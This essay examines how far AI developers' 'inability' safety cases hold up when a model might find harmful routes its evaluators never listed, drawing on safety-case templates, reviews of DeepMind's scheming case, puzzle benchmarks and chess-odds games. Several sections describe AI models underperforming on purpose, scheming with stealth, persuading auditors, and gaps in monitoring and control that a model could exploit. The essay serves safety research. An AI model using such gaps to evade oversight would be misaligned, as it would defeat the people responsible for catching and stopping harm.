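# How much weight to give the claim that an AI model cannot do something dangerous, when it might find methods its evaluators did not think of

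## What it means to argue that a model cannot do something

AI companies test their most advanced models before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If a model fails the tests, its developer can argue that the model is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Researchers call this an inability argument. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, notes that anyone who uses such tests to show that a system is safe is already making this argument, even if they don't write it out. But the tests cover methods the testers thought of, and a model might succeed by one that nobody considered. The weight of the argument therefore depends on how likely such a method is to exist and how likely the testers were to find it.

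Inability arguments usually belong to a larger document, the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Safety cases developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies there had shown safety by following design rules, but after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave nobody a reason to examine the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, the developer has to convince a reader who starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The safety case also has to state what level of risk is acceptable. In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a model poses unacceptable risk if its yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher.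 It is hard to show that the chance is below that level when the only evidence is tests the model failed.

Buhl and colleagues also note a long-standing criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and hard to review. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still finds safety cases in the safety policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas.

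### Four reasons why the robber will not steal the diamond

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments available to a developer into four kinds. They explain these by comparing the AI system to a robber and the harm to the theft of a diamond.

If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. This is an inability argument. If the robber is a capable adult in jail, the diamond is safe because of the jail, which is a control argument. If the robber is free and able to steal but does not, the case for safety is a trustworthiness argument. In a deference argument, the owner accepts the word of the head of the security service that the diamond is safe. In the AI version, an AI adviser with a proven record gives that assurance.

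Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these kinds of argument in order as models grow stronger. They think inability arguments can be very strong but will not last, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Safety cases still use inability claims after those claims are no longer enough on their own, because the control argument includes the claim that the model cannot escape its controls. Clymer and colleagues support that claim in the same way, by listing the means of escape and testing them, which works only if the list is good enough.

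People sometimes support the claim that a model cannot do something with reasons to think it will not. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as an example the claim that a system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and pairs it with training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. But a model that refuses may still be able to comply, and one way to modify it is to train it to stop refusing.

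### The standard inability argument

Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into six premises. This report uses the word *routes* for what they call "strategies", meaning particular ways of causing a particular harm.

1. A red team (people, or people with AI tools, who look for ways to produce the harm that the safety case rules out) has listed routes that users or the model itself could take if nothing restricted the model.
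2. The red team has designed proxy tasks. These are safe test tasks, chosen so that a model which fails them could not follow the listed routes.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further, to pass them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at those tasks.
5. The model will go on failing them for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
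6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the model at finding routes to the harm.

Evaluators use proxy tasks because nobody can responsibly test whether a model can cause the actual harm. For the harm "terrorists develop a bioweapon", Clymer and colleagues consider the route in which a terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions. Their proxy is a set of questions about bioweapon development, which a model passes by scoring above 50%. A model that cannot answer half the questions is unlikely to write usable instructions. For the theft of another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the route is a break-in over the network, and the proxy is spotting flaws in a login system. Each proxy tests only one route to the harm. A model that cannot spot login flaws might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password, and its failure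 at the proxy is no evidence about whether it could.

Premises 3 and 4 concern elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or fine-tuning a model so that a test shows the best it can do. Testers need it because the same model can do far better with a careful prompt than with a careless one, and because an advanced model might underperform on purpose. Clymer and colleagues prefer to have red-team members carry out the proxy task themselves and then train the model on records of how they did it. If the model still fails, they count that as strong evidence of inability, with the reservation that it covers only the methods in the records. A model that has another method might not reveal it under this training, so the result, like the list of routes, depends partly on which methods the testers thought of.

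The discussion from here on concerns the sixth premise. Even if the first five hold for every route on the list, the conclusion can be false, because the model needs only one unlisted route to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some routes, so they ask only for a team that is competitive enough.

To argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, a developer has to work out who might want to use it to cause harm, how badly they want to, and what resources they have. Users will also keep inventing scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools or a working procedure, and a red team is unlikely to have found the best scaffolding for any given task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think that testers could in principle do better than attackers at finding what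 a model can do, because testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. That advantage lasts only until somebody steals or publishes the weights.

A model acting on its own account may also use abilities that its testers failed to bring out, and devise methods that they never considered. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could address this worry by testing how well the model plans. That helps, but a finding that the model plans poorly is another inability claim, and it also depends on which tasks the testers thought to set.

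### Four meanings of "cannot"

The conclusion that a model cannot do something may mean any of these:

- Nobody has seen the model do it.
- The model failed when somebody tested it.
- The model lacks a resource or skill that the task requires.
- Logic or physics rules it out.

The first statement is true of every task that nobody has tried. The second is a report on particular trials. The third is a claim about the model, which those trials may or may not support. Only the fourth covers methods that nobody has thought of.

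The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a good golfer who misses an easy putt but presumably had the ability to make it. It also describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability. The third meaning of "cannot" runs these two together, and the difference matters for safety because someone can easily give a model the tools it lacks. An inability argument is supposed to hold even with every restriction removed, so its conclusion has to be that the model lacks the general ability. One family of theories in the encyclopedia's survey treats ability as possibility under some set of conditions. On that view, "cannot" is incomplete until someone specifies the conditions, and a test report gives only the conditions of the test.

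Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how wide the gap between the second and third meanings can be. The company argued that the model lacked the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that it would need to do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers spent about three months on the case. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged that the test failures gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on those tasks, but found weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use.

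A 2025 dispute over puzzles shows the longer slide, from the second meaning to the fourth. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave four kinds of puzzle to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved the puzzle with small stacks, but their performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks, even when the prompt gave them the procedure. This result shows failure in a test, which is the second meaning. The paper's conclusion also suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The word "may" hedges this claim, but a fundamental barrier is close to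 the fourth meaning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the failures had different causes. Models write in word fragments called tokens, and each move takes about ten. The full solution for more than 12 or 13 disks would therefore exceed the permitted length of an answer, so the models lacked a resource. In another puzzle, a river crossing, the larger versions had no solution, so logic ruled out success for any solver, but the scoring still counted these results against the models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also found unsolvable puzzles in the experiments. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

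Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the tallest towers, and pointed out that most of their result did not depend on these cases. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the models made their first mistake at around move 40, far short of any length limit. They also failed a river crossing that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, because the models did fail, and mostly for reasons other than running out of space to answer.

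In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, cast doubt on the barrier. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that is not a reasoning model. They called it separately for each move, gave it the strategy and the current position, discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and repeated the question until one answer led every other by three votes.

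Suppose that a model gets one move in a thousand wrong. Its chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly is less than one in 10^455, so the task looks impossible. Voting on each move until one option leads by k votes can make the task feasible without making the model's individual answers more accurate. If each answer is correct with probability p and all wrong votes are for the same move, the vote picks the right move with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the error per move drops to about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time, provided that the errors are independent.

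The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows that the model can carry out a plan but does not show whether it could have found one. The result also applies to the whole arrangement of calls and votes rather than the model alone. That arrangement still counts, because an inability argument has to cover whatever people could build around a model.

### Lower and upper bounds

The claim that a model cannot do something means that every feasible way of running it would fail. One success is enough to disprove this, but testers can only try some of the ways. The best score they find may be lower than the best the model could achieve, so a test result is a lower bound on the model's ability. A safety case needs an upper bound, which is a level the model would not reach by any feasible method.

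This is Barnett and Thiergart's main objection to testing as a basis for safety, and they give an example of how far apart the two scores can be. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaws. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The 5% was a correct measurement, but it was not an upper limit on what the model could do.

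A success also has limits as proof. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple sense, but had no control over the outcome. One lucky success may therefore be weak evidence of reliability. For many harms, unreliability offers little protection, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Success at a proxy task proves only the ability to do that task. When a model passes a quiz on bioweapons, the developer loses its reason for saying that the model could not guide anyone through making one, but the result does not show that the model could.

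Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failure in a test is not, by itself, strong evidence that an ability is missing, which goes a little too far as a general rule. Nobody has proved an upper bound on the abilities of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but Clymer and colleagues are surely right that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It falls so far short at so many different things that an unknown method would have to make up for nearly everything. The AI Security Institute similarly holds that an inability argument can be good for a system of low enough ability, and that confidence in it should fall as test scores approach the level that would count as dangerous.

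## The steps that depend on what evaluators thought of

An inability argument is easier to check when somebody has written down every step. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for cyberattacks. It lays out the steps from the claim that a system is safe down to the model's test scores, which a developer would have to fill in. At nearly every step, somebody has to draw up a list.

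### From the top claim to the test scores

The template starts with the claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The developer divides this claim by kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI. Goemans and colleagues follow only the cyber branch. They split cyberattacks into conventional and novel, then split the conventional ones into risk models. A risk model describes who or what causes a harm, by what means and against what target.

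In the main example, the system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the power or water supply. This attacker might be a data analyst who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise such a person to the next tier of attacker, who has one to three years of professional security experience.

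The proxy tasks in the template are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver looks for a string of text hidden in a practice system. One set tests skill at finding flaws and another tests skill at exploiting them. The evaluators set the pass mark by estimating how people at each tier would do with only an internet search to help them. They also choose set-ups in which the model works alone, works with hints from an evaluator, or assists a human novice. Then the developer reports the scores and argues that the tests drew out the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues consider the possibility that the tests fell short because the evaluators made too little effort or the model underperformed on purpose.

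The argument works only if each of these lists is complete, or complete enough.

| What the developer lists | What has to be true of the list | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of risk | It includes every major kind, and the acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one | Assessments by governments and other outsiders, or a hazard analysis |
| Conventional and novel attacks | Every attack is one or the other | True by definition |
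| Risk models for conventional attacks | It includes at least the easiest ones that could do unacceptable harm | Published research on risks, outside review |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails them could not carry out the risk model | Experiments with people, expert opinion |
| Features of the proxy tasks that matter | Only the choice of tasks and the pass mark matter | None |
| Test set-ups | They cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Expert opinion |
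| Causes of under-elicitation | Too little effort and deliberate underperformance are the only important ones | None |

Goemans and colleagues openly leave two of these as assumptions without evidence. Most of the others rest at least partly on expert opinion, which is also where the lists came from. A second group of experts may well notice something the first missed, but if both learned from the same past attacks, they are likely to miss the same things. Some attack methods may also be missing from the lists because governments keep them secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem.

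They don't claim to have solved any of this. They treat each claim as either true or false, leave probabilities to later work, and call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

### Attacks of a kind nobody has seen

In the template, conventional attacks rely on well-understood techniques that attackers already use. Evaluators can list these and test for them. Goemans and colleagues accept that the risk models for novel attacks may be impossible to foresee, so they propose no tests for such attacks. Instead, the developer has to show that it monitors the system, its users and the wider world of cyberattacks, will revise the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and has an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

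They treat the two categories as opposites that cover every possible attack, but their definitions leave a gap. Novel attacks use "currently unknown methods". A technique that a researcher has published but no attacker has used fits neither category, because it is known but nobody has observed it in an attack. A developer could close the gap by counting every attack that is not conventional as novel. The novel category would then include everything the evaluators failed to think of, and no test would provide evidence about it.

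Monitoring and an emergency shutdown are safeguards, so this half of the template is also no longer an inability argument. The developer is arguing that the model cannot carry out known attacks and that somebody would notice and stop the rest. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, make a similar complaint about Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They think it was really a control case because it assumed oversight inside the company.

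Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for this plan, meaning stated reasons why a step in a safety case might fail. The first is that a novel attack could cause harm before anyone notices and responds. This is worse for a model whose weights are public, because other people run copies that the developer can't monitor or shut down. The second is that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or take it off the market. Goemans and colleagues leave both to be addressed in a full safety case.

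Later work gives some reason to take them seriously. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI company controls the coding agents it uses internally. The documents described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session has ended, so a correct order to stop the agent could come too late. They also identified who had authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but not who could cut it back. Someone may have that authority without appearing in public documents, but an outsider could not rely on an emergency plan without knowing who can start it.

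In 2024, Goemans and colleagues could say that no language model had led to a novel kind of cyberattack. By August 2026, Barrett and colleagues had cited an incident involving an OpenAI agent and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence of stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's awareness of its own circumstances. They thought it had more to do with security engineering than with a new conceptual problem, so it is better evidence of growing skill than of a new category of attack.

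### Testing only the easiest risk models

There are far too many combinations of attacker, means and target to test them all. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers test at least the "easiest" risk models, the ones that need the least sophisticated abilities. If the system cannot help with those, they consider it unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Written out, the reasoning has four premises:

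1. Evaluators can rank risk models by how much ability each one requires.
2. They have found the least demanding ones that could still do unacceptable harm.
3. The model cannot carry out those risk models or help anyone else to do so.
4. A model that cannot manage a less demanding risk model cannot manage a more demanding one.

If all four were true, failure at a few tasks would give an upper bound on what the model could do, even by routes that nobody had listed. The shortcut is attractive because evaluators would need to find only the bottom of the list.

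The second premise still depends on what the evaluators thought of, because a route they missed may be easier than all the ones they listed. They may overlook a route because it is crude, or because it takes more patience than any person has.

Goemans and colleagues do not state the fourth premise. They base their tiers of attacker on human experience and budgets, and their pass marks on human performance, so the premise requires that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the model, and in the same order. This is roughly true of people compared with one another, because they tend to learn simple skills before the advanced ones that build on them, but a model did not learn its skills by working its way up through a profession.

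Some evidence suggests that the order can differ. Google DeepMind compared its model with people on five stealth tasks, and Barrett and colleagues note that the comparison came out the opposite way on two of them. The human scores were noisy, so this is weak evidence, but it concerns a single skill, where the order should be most stable.

In the puzzle experiments described earlier, a small model given the strategy and a voting procedure completed a Tower of Hanoi that hardly anyone could, while stronger reasoning models failed a short river crossing. The set-ups differ too much for a clean comparison, but long, repetitive tasks that exhaust people may suit a model well.

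These examples show that the order can change, but not how often it does for cyberattacks. Even rare exceptions could matter if there are many risk models. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model fails the easiest one, and each of 20 harder ones has a 2% chance of needing something the model happens to be good at. If the chances are independent, the probability that it can manage at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Abilities usually go together, which would lower this figure. A developer could check the fourth premise directly by testing the model on a sample of harder risk models, especially those where speed, memory or endless repetition helps. If the model does badly at all of them, the shortcut becomes much more convincing.

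### A missing harm, a missing route and a missing method

Evaluators can overlook a harm, a route to a harm they listed, or a way of doing a task they listed. Each kind of omission breaks a different step of the template.

A missing harm is a kind of damage that appears nowhere in the assessment. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets thresholds for misuse, for AI research and development, and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that these categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that also has aims of its own. They also leave out mistakes and the harms that can arise when many AI systems interact. DeepMind researchers had discussed both in another paper, but the framework still did not cover them. Such an omission breaks the first step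 of the template, the division into kinds of risk. Evaluators then write no risk models or proxy tasks for the missing harm, and scores on the other tests cannot make up for their absence.

A missing route is a way of causing a listed harm that the evaluators did not list. DeepMind's case rested partly on the claim that severe harm requires expert stealth, so the reviewers looked for severe harm that had needed none. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

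CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, and a model could follow the same route only if somebody gave it similar access. But companies already give coding agents access to important systems, and a harmful change that looks like a mistake may need little stealth. A missing route refutes the claim that the list of risk models is good enough. It also makes the proxy tasks less informative, because a model could fail every test of stealth and still cause harm this way. If the route uses an unknown technique, only the monitoring and the emergency plan remain.

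A missing method is an unexpected way of doing a task that the evaluators did list. Goemans and colleagues note in a footnote that a model that cannot learn the method demonstrated in fine-tuning may still find another that works. Barrett and colleagues give another example. Evaluators might test whether an agent understands the system it is running on, assuming that it must understand the system to interfere with it. But the agent might manage to interfere without that understanding, by trying one configuration after another until something worked.

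A method the evaluators did not think of undermines the claims about test set-ups and under-elicitation, since more attempts or different tools might have revealed it. It also undermines the claim about proxy tasks if the method works in the real task but the test's rules exclude it, for instance by limiting the number of attempts. Ordinary testing can sometimes reveal such a method by luck, because the model may use it and pass. Testing is much less likely to reveal a harm the evaluators did not think of, because nobody has written a test for it.

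### Stating the assumptions openly

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. For a model that already exists, they list three:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks could not do the dangerous ones.
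- The tests drew out the model's full abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for predictions about future models. One is that certain lesser abilities always appear before the dangerous ones. Another is that evaluators have enough time to notice these lesser abilities before the dangerous ones appear. If a developer cannot justify its assumptions, it should draw no conclusions beyond the specific tests, and they would have regulators halt development.

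They think developers may be able to justify the first three assumptions where the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators then need to find only the routes that malicious people could find, though this is demanding if those people work for a government. They are much more doubtful about AI acting on its own, because "AI systems may notice threat vectors that humans do not". A system might also succeed by non-human methods that require no skill at the proxy tasks. Under their rule, the two unsupported assumptions in the cyber template would not be acceptable in a real safety case.

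Publishing an assumption is useful because it makes the assumption easier to challenge. The outside review of DeepMind's case found a missing route because the company had stated plainly that severe harm required stealth. But a reviewer judging whether a list of routes is complete must look for missing ones, and may know little that the evaluators did not. Barnett and Thiergart also make a sensible exception to publication for information that would alert malicious people to new routes, so the public could not check some of the most important entries.

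In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they make researchers think more clearly. But the same discussion includes a warning that someone whose job is to argue for safety has a motive to overlook reasons for doubt. Some researchers would therefore add a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous.

### Whether hazard analysis would find what is missing

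Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use set procedures, called hazard analysis, to work out how a system could cause harm. Feakins and two co-authors at the University of York complain that AI safety cases neglect this analysis. In their view, developers test a finished model and call it safe because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and tests before release are only part of the evidence.

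They also object that Goemans and colleagues give evidence but no argument for the cyber template's claim about novel attacks. This objection seems right. A monitoring system and an emergency plan do not establish that the risk is acceptable unless the developer also argues that it could detect an attack and respond before the attack did serious harm.

The charge of neglect is partly unfair to the researchers. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on established techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences. Goemans and colleagues suggest using the same technique to support their list of risks. The charge is more justified against the companies. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions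 and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Feakins and colleagues do not supply a complete list of hazards either. Their worked example covers two dangers that AI safety researchers had already identified, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction.

Mylius recommends systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each control action, they ask whether harm could result from not taking it, taking it, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon. Finally they work out what could cause each failure.

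The questions force analysts to consider possibilities that might never come up in a workshop. For example, Mylius identified the possibility that an AI agent could persuade the human auditor who checks its work. In a trial of STPA on the reliability of Google's services, two engineers working part-time for five months found a number of defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, STPA starts from the threat scenarios. Its results may suggest new ones, but the analysis can easily miss a harm that nobody names at the beginning.

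Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a company's internal coding agent and found dangers that tests of the model alone would not reveal. In one case, the agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which the company judges the agent's later work. Any consistent bias in the agent then becomes part of the checks that should catch it. This can happen even if nothing breaks and the agent has no harmful aim. An evaluator who looked only at the model's test scores would be unlikely to list this route.

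They acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and that other analysts using the same methods would probably produce a different one. They also note that one of the methods assumes nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it is poorly suited to a model trying to evade them. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and warn that this could have skewed which ones they considered.

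Looking at how other fields handle similar problems can also help. Barrett and colleagues wrote a trial safety case for a coding agent at an imaginary robotics company and compared it with official British guidance on employees who betray their employers. They realised they had not considered whether the agent might influence staff or help a malicious person get into the company's systems.

Such techniques are most useful for harms and routes that involve the organisation around a model, because analysts can draw a diagram of the organisation and question each part. They help much less with finding methods the model might use that evaluators did not think of. This is because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains, classical safety engineering starts from a specification of what a system does and known ways it fails, whereas developers discover what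 an AI model can do only after they have trained it. An analyst can ask what would happen if an agent sent a command at the wrong time, but a diagram of the company does not list the ways the agent might solve a problem.

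## The argument from routes nobody can imagine, and its critics

Some writers on AI risk hold that once a model is capable enough, its evaluators' failure to think of a route to some harm is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Their argument has three premises:

1. The model can search strategies that its evaluators do not consider.
2. At least one of those strategies would work.
3. The model could find it and carry it out.

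If all three premises were true, the inability claim would be false. Nobody knows that they are, so each premise has to include a "may", and the conclusion is only that the inability claim deserves less confidence than the test results suggest. How much less depends on how likely the second and third premises are to be true for a particular model and harm.

### Vinge, Yudkowsky and the stronger chess player

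The novelist Vernor Vinge encountered this problem in his fiction. He never wrote the story he thought important, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge decided that extrapolation breaks down when a writer tries to imagine minds greater than his own. By the time he wrote *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he expected technology to create such minds soon.

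Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, turned this into a claim about prediction. He was the main contributor on AI to Arbital, an online reference work whose entry *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted all its moves. They did know that its moves would be aimed at winning, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves. Similarly, a weak player can expect to lose to a strong one without any idea how.

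Being unable to predict a stronger player's moves differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second machine picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random machine. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your chances are worse than you thought, whereas the same move from the random machine improves your chances.

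Inability arguments are difficult to make because evaluators may fail to foresee a route whether the model has none or is better at finding routes than they are. But the chess example assumes a skilled opponent, and the model's skill is in dispute. People expected Deep Blue to win because they had seen it play well. A model that has never caused a particular harm has no such record, so the example shows that someone can lose to an unforeseen method, but not that evaluators should expect to.

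The first premise does not require a model more intelligent than people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system could be less competent than a human overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle. In the entry's more extreme example, someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might think of running river water through it, but would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

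Even so, a model that tries methods people have not considered may find none that work. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. Chemists know the rules well enough to say that no agent could do it, however intelligent. The second premise therefore needs separate support, and games are a good test because their rules are known and their results are clear.

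### Noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 different games, and a computer can check them all. Casselman (2024) notes in *Looking ahead* that people can also work the game out completely by elementary reasoning. A player who makes no mistakes can always get at least a draw, so even a superhuman player has no winning strategy to find, and the second premise is false here.

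This holds only if the players are limited to moves on the board. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win a real game of chess, including bribing or drugging the opponent and switching pieces while they look away. The same methods would work in noughts and crosses. LessWrong's *Logical game* therefore separates the real game from a "logical" version, in which only the board and two players exist and the rules of the game are the laws of physics. Only the logical version of noughts and crosses is indisputably a game whose strategies people can list in full.

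Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* gives two conditions under which people cannot rule out methods they have not thought of. The possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to find all the best ones, and what people know about how the domain works does not let them set absolute limits on what could happen. Both conditions probably hold for most serious harms. A cyberattack, for example, can go through software, hardware, suppliers or staff, and nobody has a complete description of any of these.

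Arbital makes a fairly modest claim about such domains. For any superintelligence with more than the most restricted options, it proposes a probability of at least one in three that the system could do things people had not thought of, but it does not explain how it arrived at that figure. The figure is also not the probability of any particular harm, since a system may have many surprising options without any of them leading to a biological weapon.

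### Chess with pieces missing

Nobody can list every line of play in chess, but you can easily make it harder for the stronger player to win by removing some of their pieces before the game, which is called giving odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal used odds games to test the idea that superior intelligence is bound to win. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated D points below an opponent should score about 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. titotal was rated about 1100 and the chess program Stockfish about 3549, so without odds titotal should score roughly one point per 1.3 million games.

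When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal drew, and titotal needed another 30 games to win one. The winning method was to exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a player facing an opponent without a queen has 39 points of material against 30. After both sides lose their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, so the advantage has grown from 30% to 50%, and fewer pieces are left for setting traps. The games led titotal to conclude that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

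But Stockfish is not designed to play with a large handicap. Ordinary chess programs assume the opponent will find the best reply. This gives a player who is a queen down little help in choosing a move, because every move loses against the best replies. Contributors to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, have trained versions for odds games, using programs that imitate human players. These versions avoid equal trades, which makes titotal's method harder to use. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that they are far better than normal engines at giving odds, at least against opponents trained on human games.

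The special training made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches at knight odds against grandmasters with almost identical ratings, the first using a regular version of the engine and the second a specialised one. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match at rook odds in which the human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move.

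| Match | Missing piece | Pace | Engine's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Fast | 2, 2, 6 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Fast | 6, 7, 1 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | Fast | 7, 5, 2 |
| 17 club players and masters, November 2025 | Rook | Slow | 18, 8, 5 |

Nakamura, one of the strongest fast players in the world, expected the missing rook to make more of a difference. By December 2025, a human needed to be nearly as strong as an International Master (a title below grandmaster, with a rating around 2400) just to break even in fast games against the version that starts without a queen. Thinking time explains some of the contrast with titotal's result. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the gap between fast and slow play is about 600 rating points for strong players at rook odds. Even if the full 600 points applied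 at queen odds, the break-even player in slow games would be rated about 1800, far above titotal.

There are still limits to the handicap the engine can overcome. In a 2026 contest it gave up its queen in return for one knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), titled players tried more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only one of them, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The project expects the engine to do noticeably worse as its opponents get more time. With still fewer pieces, almost anyone can beat it. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess beat it after several attempts when it started without bishops or knights. Under the rules of chess, a player left with only a king can never give checkmate.

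The games therefore support titotal's general point, but not the limit the experiment seemed to show. Stockfish's losses set only a lower bound on how well a chess program could play without a queen, and a program that other people trained for the purpose did much better.

They also show that the second premise depends partly on the defender. Against perfect play, a program without its queen almost certainly couldn't win. Engines that give odds win because people make mistakes. In the Jerusalem games at rook odds, nobody with an accuracy score below 97% beat the engine. People can defend perfectly at noughts and crosses, but not in a chess position or on a hospital's computer network.

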